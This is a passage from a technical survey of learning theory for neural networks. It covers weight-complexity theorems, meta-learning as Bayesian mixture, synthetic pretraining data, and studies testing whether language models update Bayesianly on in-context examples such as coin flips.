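Bushnaq states this missing step as a conjecture. For a suitable network design, the learner's loss would exceed that of any program within the limits by at most the program's length, plus a fixed amount for describing the bounded machine inside the network and a small tolerance per label. He thinks the conjecture is probably false for network designs in general, since many cannot simulate such a machine. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can, and he originally expected that to be enough, but he found a proof "trickier than I thought". He is more confident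 of the reverse, that averaging over programs works nearly as well as averaging over a network's weights, because a program with enough time can simulate the network.

Even a proof of the conjecture would apply only to Bayesian averaging. Experiments comparing such averaging with gradient descent have given mixed results.

### The smallest weights that compute a function

Musat proves a link between weights and program length that doesn't depend on volume. His theorem is about looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. Their working memory grows by one position each time, so they can simulate any Turing machine. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum.

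Raise the absolute value of each weight to the power p, with p at least 1, and add up the results. With p = 2 this is the sum of squares, the quantity that weight decay traditionally penalises. Let S(f) be the smallest such sum for any network that computes the function f. Then

S(f) / δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) grows.

To show that the weights can't be any smaller, Musat turns a network into a program. Suppose N weights are non-zero. At most N units have any incoming connection, and one can delete nearly all the others. The program lists the remaining weights, using about log₂ N bits for the location of each one and comparatively few bits for its value. For 1,000 non-zero weights, the locations take about 10,000 bits. A fixed simulator then runs the network from this list. The function's complexity is therefore at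 most about N × log₂ N, so N must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f). Each non-zero weight adds at least δᵖ to the sum.

To show that weights this small are enough, he turns a program into a network. The network has a large square table of weights, each either 0 or δ, and stores the program in the positions of the non-zero entries. In a large enough table, each non-zero entry can carry nearly log₂ n bits of an n-bit program. A small circuit with one pointer for the row and one for the column reads an entry on every pass through the loop. The rest of the network simulates a universal machine that runs the stored program.

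The two sides of the formula approach each other slowly. With the table sizes in the proof, a program of a million bits takes about 375,000 non-zero entries, while the formula gives 50,000. For a trillion bits, the proof's figure is still about twice the formula's. Other table sizes would narrow the gap, but the theorem gives no exact figure for any particular function.

Its consequence for training concerns two quantities that one might minimise:

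- with weight decay: −log₂ P(data | f) + λ × S(f), where λ is the strength of the decay
- with a prior proportional to 2^(−K(f)): −log₂ P(data | f) + K(f)

The second is a code length, the number of bits it takes to describe the function and then use it to describe the data. Musat proves that minimising the first quantity gives a code length whose ratio to the shortest possible one tends to 1 as the task becomes more complex. This requires λ to be close to the logarithm of the shortest code length, divided by δᵖ. A rough estimate of that length is enough, because doubling it from one million to two million bits raises its logarithm by only 5%.

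Two code lengths can differ by many bits even when their ratio is close to 1. If the shortest code has a million bits, one that is 1% longer has 10,000 extra bits, so the function and data it describes are together less probable by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The universal prior's fixed bound on regret is much tighter.

The result also concerns only the global optimum, the best network of any size, and no general procedure can find it. If a program could calculate the smallest possible weights for printing any given sequence, then by the theorem another program could use it to search for sequences whose complexity exceeds some large number m, and print the first one it finds. This second program would need only the search instructions and the number m, which takes about log₂ m bits to write down. The sequence would then have a program shorter than m bits, which contradicts its complexity being greater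 than m.

### The optimum and the rest of the posterior

Under a bell-curve prior for each weight, the network with the smallest sum of squared weights is the most probable of those that fit the data equally well. (Musat points out that the weight decay now commonly used no longer has this exact Bayesian interpretation.) But a random draw from this prior almost never lands near the smallest weights. With a million weights and a standard deviation of 1, the sum of squares is practically certain to be within 1% of a million. A network's prior over functions depends on how much volume each function occupies in weight space, and the size of the smallest weights that produce a function doesn't determine that volume.

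Musat briefly examines whether ordinary weight priors could match the universal prior, and his partial results are negative. He draws all the weights independently and lets the network grow without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with small weights overall tends to 0. If that number stays finite, almost every network drawn produces no output on any input.

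The result might differ when the number of non-zero weights keeps growing, because a network with a large sum of weights can still compute a simple function, and many might. Musat lists this as an open question. He contrasts his findings with the positive findings of Mingard and colleagues for networks without loops.

We can't instead define a prior directly by making each function's probability proportional to β^(−S), where β is a constant and S is the function's smallest sum of weights in units of δᵖ. There are too many functions for this to work. Roughly S^S of them need a sum of S, so their unnormalized probabilities would add up to about (S/β)^S. This is more than 1 for every S above β, so the total over all functions is infinite. The universal prior avoids the problem because its penalty for each non-zero weight grows with the size of the network.

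Peter Shaw and colleagues (2026), whose work Musat also describes, use the fact that transformers can simulate Turing machines to construct a prior over parameters that depends on the algorithmic complexity of the function they compute. They also propose a quantity that training could minimise to find transformers that this prior favours. Their method would deliberately build a bias towards short programs into networks, so it doesn't explain why existing networks generalise.

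### A soft preference for simplicity

In 2024 Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that one flexible model with a soft preference for simplicity can generalise across very different domains, because the data in those domains tend to have simple structure. This argument doesn't require the model to match the universal prior closely. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of those colleagues, developed the argument further in 2025.

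A soft preference for simple hypotheses can be better than a strict limit. Suppose a learner gives 99% of its weight to a mixture of simple patterns and 1% to Laplace's rule. If one of the patterns holds, including Laplace's rule adds at most 0.015 bits to the learner's total loss. If none of them holds, the learner's total loss is at most 6.7 bits more than that of Laplace's rule, whereas a learner that allowed only the simple patterns could do far worse. So a model can include complicated hypotheses with little extra loss, as long as their combined weight is small.

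The large-weight tanh networks didn't meet that condition, and Teney and colleagues' experiments are evidence against a single bias for all domains. The argument also depends on there being one relevant sense of "simple".

### Which universal prior?

Sterkenburg argues that comparing a learner with the universal prior tells us very little until we fix a description language. For example, the reversed rule expects blue after seeing green. To present it as an approximation to the universal prior, someone can choose a universal machine that gives this rule a very short code, then set the limits on the calculation so low that the machine imitates nothing else. Raising the limits would gradually bring in every other program and lead to a genuine universal prior. The same method works for any computable predictor, including one that never learns.

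Every predictor prefers simple sequences in some language, so adding that the learner must prefer them doesn't help. For example, in a code based on the reversed rule's probabilities, ten alternating stones are simpler than ten green ones.

Unlike the universal prior, a real network can't be reliable for all computable sources, because of Putnam's argument. Sterkenburg therefore thinks researchers should ask which kinds of data suit a network's restrictive bias.

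He applies this to the work of Mingard and colleagues, who suggest that the optimality of Solomonoff induction might be relevant to neural networks. He considers their measurements interesting and possibly significant, because they link the prior of certain networks to a well-known compression method and to the structure of real data. But he doubts that treating that prior as a stand-in for a universal one is useful or even meaningful, and he sees identifying the bias as only a starting point.

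The measurements do answer part of his objection. Researchers used a standard compression method that they hadn't designed around the network, and the results could have gone against them. For example, Dingle and colleagues' random matrix procedure favoured some outputs without favouring simple ones. The claim that these networks favour functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity is therefore a definite one that doesn't hold for many other systems, though it is weaker than a claim about Kolmogorov complexity.

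Musat's theorem only partly answers the objection. A network's design provides a specific description language, in which the weights are the program. But the theorem holds whichever universal machine defines K(f), because switching machines changes K(f) by at most a constant, which becomes negligible as K(f) grows. The theorem therefore can't show which of two particular functions needs smaller weights, or how a network will continue a sequence of 100 green stones.

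Bushnaq's conjecture would be a better answer. It compares the learner with every program that runs within stated limits on a stated machine, and most predictors would fail that comparison. For instance, the reversed rule loses at least one bit on every green stone, while a short program that always predicts green loses nothing. The conjecture's usefulness would depend on the fixed number of bits needed to describe the machine inside the network. If that number were 10,000, the guarantee would be meaningful over a million labels but not over a thousand. Nobody has established the number for a network in actual use.

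Such a guarantee would cover only patterns that programs can compute within the limits, so Sterkenburg's point about restrictive biases would still apply. Whether that restriction does harm depends on the data. Bushnaq observes that feasible amounts of computation are enough to predict many real-world things quite well, and says he doesn't know why.

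## What prior does a model acquire from its training tasks?

A designer who wants a network to have a particular prior doesn't have to build it into the architecture. She can also supply it through the training data, with a method called meta-learning, or learning to learn. She trains one model on many sequences, each from a different source, so that it can later adapt to a new source without further training. Each round has three steps:

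1. The training program draws a source at random, such as a coin with a certain bias, and generates a sequence from it.
2. The model starts with an empty memory and predicts each item from the items before it.
3. The program adds up the log loss and shifts the parameters slightly to lower it.

The model receives only the sequence, not the identity of its source. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it can adapt only through its memory, a process called in-context learning. An LSTM's memory is a set of values that it carries from one item to the next, and a transformer's is the sequence itself.

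### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out which predictor this procedure aims at. Let w(θ) be the probability of drawing source θ, P_θ(x) the probability that this source produces the sequence x, and Q(x) the probability that the model gives to x. The expected total loss is

Σ_θ w(θ) Σₓ P_θ(x) × (−log Q(x)) = −Σₓ ξ(x) log Q(x), where ξ(x) = Σ_θ w(θ) P_θ(x).

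The loss on a sequence doesn't depend on which source produced it, so only the mixture ξ matters. A model that used ξ itself would have the lowest possible expected loss. Any other Q exceeds it by

Σₓ ξ(x) log [ξ(x)/Q(x)].

This is never negative because −ln z is at least 1 − z for every positive z. Setting z = Q(x)/ξ(x) shows that the sum, in natural logarithms, is at least Σₓ (ξ(x) − Q(x)). This lower bound is at least 0, since the probabilities ξ(x) sum to 1 and the Q(x) sum to at most 1. The sum equals 0 only if Q and ξ are the same.

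The best predictor is therefore the Bayesian mixture whose prior is the distribution of training sources.

This result describes the minimum of the loss, which a real network may not reach. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that the result holds only if the network can represent the mixture and training fully converges. The loss also does not constrain predictions after sequences that never occur in training. Ortega and colleagues warn that this matters especially for sequences longer than those in training.

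### Three collections of coins

Suppose three models each learn from a different collection of coins. In the first collection, the biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, half the coins land heads with probability 0.3 and half with probability 0.7. In the third, every coin is fair. If training reaches the minimum, the models give these probabilities of heads after a run of heads:

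| Heads so far | Any bias | 0.3 or 0.7 | Fair coins only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.580 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.638 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.694 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.6999 | 0.500 |

The first model follows Laplace's rule because its training distribution is the flat prior over biases. Ortega and colleagues trained a small network of 20 LSTM units on 100,000 ten-toss sequences of this kind. Laplace's rule uses only the numbers of heads and tails. For up to ten tosses, there are 66 possible pairs of these numbers but 2,047 different sequences. When the researchers plotted the network's memory in two dimensions, its states formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of these pairs. They had not built exchangeability, the assumption that the order of tosses doesn't matter, into the network, so it must have come from the data.

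For the second model, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. Its prediction is always a weighted average of 0.3 and 0.7, so it stays below 0.7 however many heads appear. On a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it loses about 0.17 bits per toss more than a predictor that knows the bias. More training on the same two kinds of coin would not help, because the model's predictions are already the best possible for them.

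The third model has the uniform prior, which gives Laplace's rule. If all the training sequences come from fair coins, Laplace's rule loses an average of 0.75 bits more over ten tosses than a constant prediction of 1/2, so training removes any tendency to respond to earlier tosses. The model acquires its parameters from experience, but it then doesn't learn from the tosses it sees. Training can even produce counter-induction. For example, if every sequence comes from drawing stones without replacement from an urn of five green and five blue ones, the model learns to lower its probability of green after each green stone.

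Experiments with other tasks agree with the theory. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) studied prediction tasks and bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like the Bayes-optimal ones, and each kind could approximately simulate the other's internal computation. *Universal priors* (2026) used training distributions chosen so that the exact Bayesian estimator has a fairly large error. The trained transformer stayed very close to that estimator, so it had acquired the prior's weaknesses too.

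### Choosing a prior by choosing a simulator

Meta-learning gives statisticians a new way to specify a prior. Normally they write down a distribution over hypotheses and then compute the posterior, which can be very slow. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, for which the designer only has to write a simulator. The simulator draws a hypothesis at random, such as a curve, and generates a set of labelled examples from it. A transformer trains on a great many of these artificial datasets, learning to predict a hidden label in each one from the other examples. The user then gives it a real dataset as input, and it predicts the missing label without further training.

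These networks closely approximated the Bayesian predictions for Gaussian processes and small Bayesian neural networks, and were orders of magnitude faster than standard methods. TabPFN, described in *Nature* in 2025, applies the same approach to tables of data. Its designers trained it on artificial tables generated by a simulator, so their choice of simulator determined its prior.

This makes a prior easy to inspect, because anyone can run the simulator and look at its data. The simulator's omissions matter as much as its contents. If it generates only straight lines with a little noise, the best predictor treats every real dataset as a noisy straight line, even one that clearly curves. The coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.7 are a simple case of the same problem.

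### Training on random programs

The broadest simulator would run random programs on a universal machine. Their outputs are samples from the universal prior, so a model trained on them would have that prior as its target, even though nobody can calculate it.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this with limits on the programs. They used a minimal programming language with seven instructions, in which every string of instructions is a valid program. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols. A network's probabilities always sum to 1, so the researchers aimed for the normalised version of the prior. Sampling some programs more often than others, as with biased coin flips, still leads to a universal prior, so they could favour programs with interesting outputs. This made such outputs 137 times as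 common.

They trained five kinds of network in three sizes: transformers, LSTMs, simpler recurrent networks, and two kinds of recurrent network with an added external memory. Besides the program outputs, they used two other kinds of data for comparison:

- In the first, each symbol depends on a varying number of symbols before it. The exact Bayesian mixture is computable here. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close.
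- The second consists of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. The largest transformer did best by a clear margin.

For the program outputs, the exact mixture takes too much computation to calculate, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper bound on the mixture's loss, which they calculated from a shortened version of the program behind each sequence. All the networks did better than this bound, but it is loose, so the result doesn't show how close they came to the mixture. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as the theory suggests.

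Transformers trained only on program outputs were slightly more accurate on the algorithmic tasks than a predictor that guesses at random. LSTMs transferred best to the data with varying dependence. Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols predicted well at similar lengths but failed on sequences of 1,024, whereas a universal predictor should improve as a sequence continues. Sterkenburg cites the paper's statement that Solomonoff induction "arguably solved the century-old induction problem" as an example of what its advocates claim. The experiments support a much weaker conclusion, and Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal. Because the programs were limited, even perfect training would produce a computable predictor, which must fail on some computable sequences.

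### When training comes close to the mixture

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked how much of the mixture's guarantee still holds for a model whose average loss is only slightly above the minimum. The extra error is small when averaged over sources in proportion to their share of the training data, but it can be very large for a rare source.

For example, suppose an opening occurs in one training sequence in a million, and a faulty model predicts 1/2 for each of the 10,000 tosses after that opening. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit to the loss on that sequence, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits per sequence. But if a source always produces that opening and then continues in a simple pattern, the model makes 10,000 useless predictions in a row.

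A low average loss on program outputs doesn't give a model the universal prior's guarantee for each computable source. If the model's expected loss is η bits above the minimum, its extra error on a source with weight w in the mixture can be as large as a constant times η/w. Under the universal prior, a source with complexity K has a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so the possible extra error roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, while the exact mixture's error grows only in proportion to K. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many sources can have extra error this large.

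If the mix of sources changes after training but no source becomes more than C times as common as before, the error is at most a constant times log C + Cη. This supports adding synthetic examples of tasks that are rare in the training data but important in use.

### Synthetic data before natural data

Researchers have since tested whether artificial data can prepare a model for real text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) continues Grau-Moya and colleagues' work most directly. It uses two transformers, both starting with random parameters. One, the generator, writes programs in a similar minimal language, and the other, the learner, predicts their outputs.

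To encourage the generator to write useful programs, the reward measures how closely the parameter update from a new output aligns with the learner's recent updates. Outputs the learner has already mastered earn little because they produce almost no update, and random symbols earn little because they produce updates in unrelated directions. Rewarding outputs for being hard to predict would fail because a program could earn that reward by adding random symbols.

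The researchers tested the learner on natural text, images, speech, melodies and DNA without training it on any of them. Its loss fell steadily as they used more computation, at a rate comparable to that of training directly on natural data, though the loss itself was not necessarily as low. They did use some natural data, because they chose settings such as the learning rate based on loss on text and DNA.

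They also trained models on programs drawn from a fixed universal prior, without an adaptive generator, and these models improved much more slowly. The fixed prior includes every program, but it gives the useful ones too little weight for a feasible amount of training to include enough of them. In another comparison, training on data from random grammars helped a lot with language-like data and less consistently with other kinds, as one would expect if models acquire a prior from the sources they are trained on.

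Other studies use artificial data as a first stage before training on text or code:

- *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that models trained on the results of random computations can learn in context on a variety of datasets, and that later training on real data is faster and generalises better.
- *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses data from simple algorithms and finds benefits for language, code and informal mathematics that persist after further training.
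- *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses grids of cells that change according to a rule computed by a small neural network. As a first stage, these data were more useful than ordinary or carefully selected web text.
- Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite the program that generates the data. The resulting models needed 9–33% fewer steps of later training to match those trained on hand-designed data.

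*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) contradicts the more optimistic of these results. It gave every model the same total computation and compared four kinds of first training stage, including cellular automata and code, with training on natural language alone. None ever beat natural language alone. Even when only 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text were available, repeating that text led to a lower loss on new text than using any artificial data. Artificial data did help when it was added to the full training on text, but the advantage disappeared by a billion tokens. The models also forgot what they had learned in the first stage.

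The theory of meta-learning makes this pattern less surprising. The predictor with the lowest expected loss on text is the same whatever the model was trained on first, so a first stage of training can only change how quickly or how closely the model approaches that predictor. The first stage can help a great deal when there is little text, but with plenty of text, the distribution of text determines the target, and any remaining benefit has to come from making training easier.

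### Few tasks or many

So far the sources came from a known distribution, but a real training set contains only finitely many tasks. Suppose a designer draws coin biases uniformly from 0 to 1 and trains a model on only those coins. With two coins, the best predictor for the training data is a mixture of the two biases. With 10,000 coins, the mixture is practically the same as Laplace's rule. One might expect a model to generalise to new coins only once there are enough training coins to bring the mixture close to Laplace's rule.

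Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that transformers generalise well before that point. In their experiments, a task is a hidden list of eight numbers. The model sees up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and an output. The output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the corresponding hidden number, plus some noise. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a bell curve, trained on those alone, and compared the model with two exact predictors:

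- The memorising predictor is Bayesian with a prior over the training tasks only. It has the lowest possible loss in training.
- The generalising predictor is Bayesian with the full bell curve as its prior. It is best on new tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the generalising predictor. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training data from the same tasks made the model more like the memorising predictor. Above it, more data made the model more like the generalising one, even though memorising would have achieved a lower loss on the training tasks.

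Imprecise memory of the training tasks doesn't seem to fully explain why the transformer does better than the memorising predictor on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each task in the predictor's prior with a small bell curve around it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. They concluded that Bayesian inference on the training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning.

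This is consistent with Ortega and colleagues' result, which describes the predictor with the lowest loss. Above the threshold, training doesn't reach that predictor, and it is still unclear why it reaches such a useful alternative instead.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch by treating training as Bayesian updating between the two predictors. In one of its settings, which is close to the coin example, each task is an urn with a certain mix of several kinds of ball, and the generalising predictor is Laplace's rule for that number of kinds. The memorising predictor is more complex because it has to store the contents of every training urn.

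In their model, after N steps of training on D tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL(D) − ΔK(D).

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. The penalty comes from a prior that resembles the universal one but uses a compression program to approximate Kolmogorov complexity. An exponent β adjusts the prior's strength. The numbers α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the trained networks.

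Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and the model generalises. As N grows, the evidence from the training tasks can outweigh the penalty, and the model switches to memorising. This accounts for earlier reports of models that learned to handle new tasks in context and later lost the ability. The switch comes when

N = [ΔK / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 1/2, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would make the switch take four times as long. More tasks increase the penalty and reduce the advantage of memorising, so the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. If the two predictors become almost identical on the training tasks, the switch may never happen in practice.

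The formula predicted the transformers' outputs very well with only three fitted numbers, including under conditions that the researchers had not used for fitting. The rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn experiments, and the formula explained 97% of the variation in the regression experiments. Its main limitation is that it considers only two predictors, which the researchers chose because they already described the networks well. The compression measure may also not reflect how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement.

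Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the finding by Raventós and colleagues that models above the threshold move only towards generalising. In their own urn experiments, models moved slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. Raventós and colleagues had trained a smaller model for up to two million steps without seeing a reversal, but a much later reversal would be consistent with both sets of results.

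The two groups also disagree about whether the models are Bayesian. A model that generalises is not Bayesian relative to a prior over the training tasks alone. Wurgaft and colleagues call it approximately Bayesian if one adds a prior that favours simple predictors and also allows for the model learning slowly from the data. Any predictor is Bayesian relative to some prior, so the label matters less than the formula's success on new conditions.

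Both studies found that larger networks can be more prone to memorising. Enlarging a small transformer raised the number of tasks it needed before it generalised, but widening an already larger one did not. Weight decay reduced the number of tasks needed but made the predictions worse overall.

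## Do language models learn from the examples in a prompt?

A large language model is trained to predict the next word of ordinary text, rather than on tasks chosen by a researcher. Yet it can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. After "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". Learning from the prompt in this way, while the model's parameters stay fixed, is called in-context learning.

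### Inference about a hidden topic

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model in effect infers what kind of text it is reading. In their account, each training document has a hidden "concept". A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the later sentences of a document well, a model has to work out its concept from the earlier ones, and it can do the same with a prompt:

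P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt), summed over concepts

This is a mixture like the one over the two mines, and its prior is how common each concept is in the training text.

However, prompts differ from ordinary text. Real biographies rarely follow "German" with another person's name, so each boundary between examples is improbable under the right concept and may even favour a wrong one. Xie and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, the right concept still becomes the most probable if each example provides more evidence for it than a boundary can provide against it. Suppose each word favours the right concept by half a bit on average, and a boundary can favour a wrong one by up to two bits. Five-word examples then favour the right concept by at least half a bit each on average, so 20 of them multiply its odds by at least about 1,000. Three-word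 examples provide only 1.5 bits, which a boundary can outweigh, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the right concept has positive prior probability. It also covers only which answer is most probable, not how probable it is. In experiments on small artificial documents, transformers and LSTMs both learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Larger models learned better from prompts even when they predicted the training documents no better than smaller ones, which the theory does not account for.

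### When a model continues the data itself

Coin tosses allow a stricter test than ordinary text, for which nobody knows the correct posterior. A Bayesian with an exchangeable prior, under which the order of the tosses doesn't affect a sequence's probability, gives the next toss and every later toss the same probability of heads. If she continues the sequence with samples from her own predictions, those predictions may change, but the average change is zero, which is called the martingale property.

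Under Laplace's rule, the average prediction after the next sample equals the current prediction. After one green stone, the rule gives green a probability of 2/3. If the next sample is green (probability 2/3), the prediction rises to 3/4, and if it is blue (1/3), it falls to 1/2. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The version of Carnap's rule that squares the counts also starts from 2/3, but it moves to 5/6 or 1/2, which average 13/18, or 0.72, so someone who used it would on average grow more confident of green without seeing another stone.

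In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) call such drift "introspective hallucinations". They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model drifts, its forecast for a patient depends on whether it generates results for other patients first.

The researchers tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They had each model continue a dataset many times and checked whether its average drift stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model.

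| Data in the prompt | Items given | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0s and 1s with a fixed chance | 50 | 25 | Most models pass, but GPT-4 fails for two of three chances |
| 0s and 1s with a fixed chance | 50 | 100 | More frequent failures |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly fails |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both fail |

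Some failures on long continuations are unsurprising. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step will do so at some point in 22% of 25-item continuations and 63% of 100-item continuations. Falck and colleagues therefore focused on short continuations and removed outliers.

They also measured uncertainty by how much the continuations differed. For a Bayesian, four times as much data should roughly halve this spread. The spread shrank more slowly than this for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

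Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. An unusual prior over the coin's bias can't explain the failures, because after 50 tosses most such priors lead to nearly the same predictions. But a Bayesian who suspects that the sequence has a pattern, or that the coin may change halfway, can fail the test too. The concepts of Xie and colleagues also allow order to matter, so the result does not refute their hypothesis. But the drug company needs the model to treat the patients as interchangeable, and the result shows that it doesn't.

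Drift can level off. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly answered commonsense questions with its own earlier answers in the prompt. Its answer probabilities drifted over the first few answers and then largely settled.

### What order effects cost

A model that violates exchangeability may still predict well. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian updating on exchangeable data, and ask how much log loss these effects add.

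Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6, and a model predicts 0.7 when the earlier tosses come in one order and 0.5 when they come in another. The average of its predictions is exactly right, but using either order alone adds about 0.03 bits to the expected loss. Chlon and colleagues prove that the expected extra loss is always the sum of the averaged prediction's error and a penalty for relying on one order.

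After 256 observations with two possible outcomes, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B. With four outcomes, it was 0.039 and 0.022. The researchers had mixed 1% of a uniform prediction into the models' own. These losses are small, but a predictor that used all 256 observations should lose even less. By a rough calculation, a predictor would lose 0.020 bits if it estimated the chance from only about 30 of them.

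Small samples are a better test because Bayesian rules differ most from the straight rule, which takes the observed frequency as the probability, when there are few observations. With four possible outcomes and one observation, the 7B model's predictions, averaged over orders, were 3.3 bits closer to a Bayesian rule than to the straight rule. That Bayesian rule, a member of Carnap's continuum, adds half an imaginary observation for each outcome. The experiment could not reliably distinguish it from Laplace's rule, which adds a whole one.

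The extra loss due to order varies with the task. Averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered the 7B model's loss on a standard set of exam questions by only 0.3%. When the prompt contained pieces of evidence for answering factual questions, averaging reduced the loss by about 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B and a tenth of that for Llama-3.1-8B.

In this reply, Chlon and colleagues score one prediction at a time on given data, whereas the martingale test by Falck and colleagues has the model build on its own samples, so small errors can accumulate. A user who only wants to predict the next outcome can tolerate an error that would mislead the drug company.

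### Coin flips

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured language models' priors about coin flips. It gave models 50 different openings, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and found that every model assigned a higher probability to "heads" than to "tails".

Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), which gave heads a probability of about 60–80% whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. Showing example flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips considerably improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, although even 100 did not bring them all the way to the true probability.

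To see how the models updated, Gupta and colleagues used sequences in which the chance of heads switched from 75% to 25% after 50 flips. They fitted a rule that multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a number γ (gamma) each time a new one arrives. Exact updating for a coin with a fixed bias has γ = 1. With a smaller γ, the past never counts for more than 1/(1 − γ) flips:

| Model | γ | Past counts for at most | γ after instruction tuning | Past counts for at most |
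|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 flips | 0.47 | 1.9 flips |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 flips | 0.31 | 1.4 flips |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 flips | 0.91 | 11.2 flips |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, and attribute most errors to poor priors. The table suggests a larger departure from Bayesian updating. After a long run of heads, a single tail would reduce the tuned Llama model's probability of heads from nearly 100% to 47%. Under Laplace's rule, one tail after 50 heads leaves it at 96%. But forgetting is sensible when the coin changes, so the fitted values may partly reflect a prior that coins can change.

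*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) kept the coin fixed and showed 100 flips, one at a time, to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their estimates all moved broadly in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 1/2, while the larger ones frequently overshot towards 0 or 1. Gupta and colleagues had found no clear benefit from size in Pythia, an older family of models.

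Samanta and colleagues also gave models a series of one person's film ratings and asked them to identify which of four types of viewer the person was, and to predict the person's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type better, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. A model can therefore get the posterior over hypotheses roughly right and still fail to use it when making predictions.

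Even these recent studies use open models from 2024 or earlier, partly because the method needs token probabilities, which users often can't get from closed models. The studies don't show how the strongest models of 2026 update.

### Feeding a model its own answers

When researchers can't read a model's prior directly from its probabilities, they can elicit it with a chain of questions. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted a method that psychologists use with people in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. The model sees some data and states a hypothesis, and a program generates new data from that hypothesis. In the next round, the model sees only the new data.

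If the model draws each hypothesis h from its posterior, the answers eventually follow its prior. Once h has the prior distribution, the data d have the probability P(d) that the learner expects, and the next hypothesis h′ has probability

Σ P(d) × P(h′ | d) = P(h′), summed over possible data.

In the example of the two emerald mines, suppose a learner's prior gives the north mine a probability of 0.9. Even if the chain starts at the south mine, with one stone per round she answers "north" with probability 0.80 after one round, 0.89 after two, and almost exactly 0.90 from then on.

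Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4. In the coin task, the model saw ten flips and estimated the share of heads in another 100 flips of the same coin. Its answers clustered near 0% and 100%, as people's do in similar experiments. In Carnap's terms, this is a prior with a small λ, under which a given coin probably lands on the same side nearly every time.

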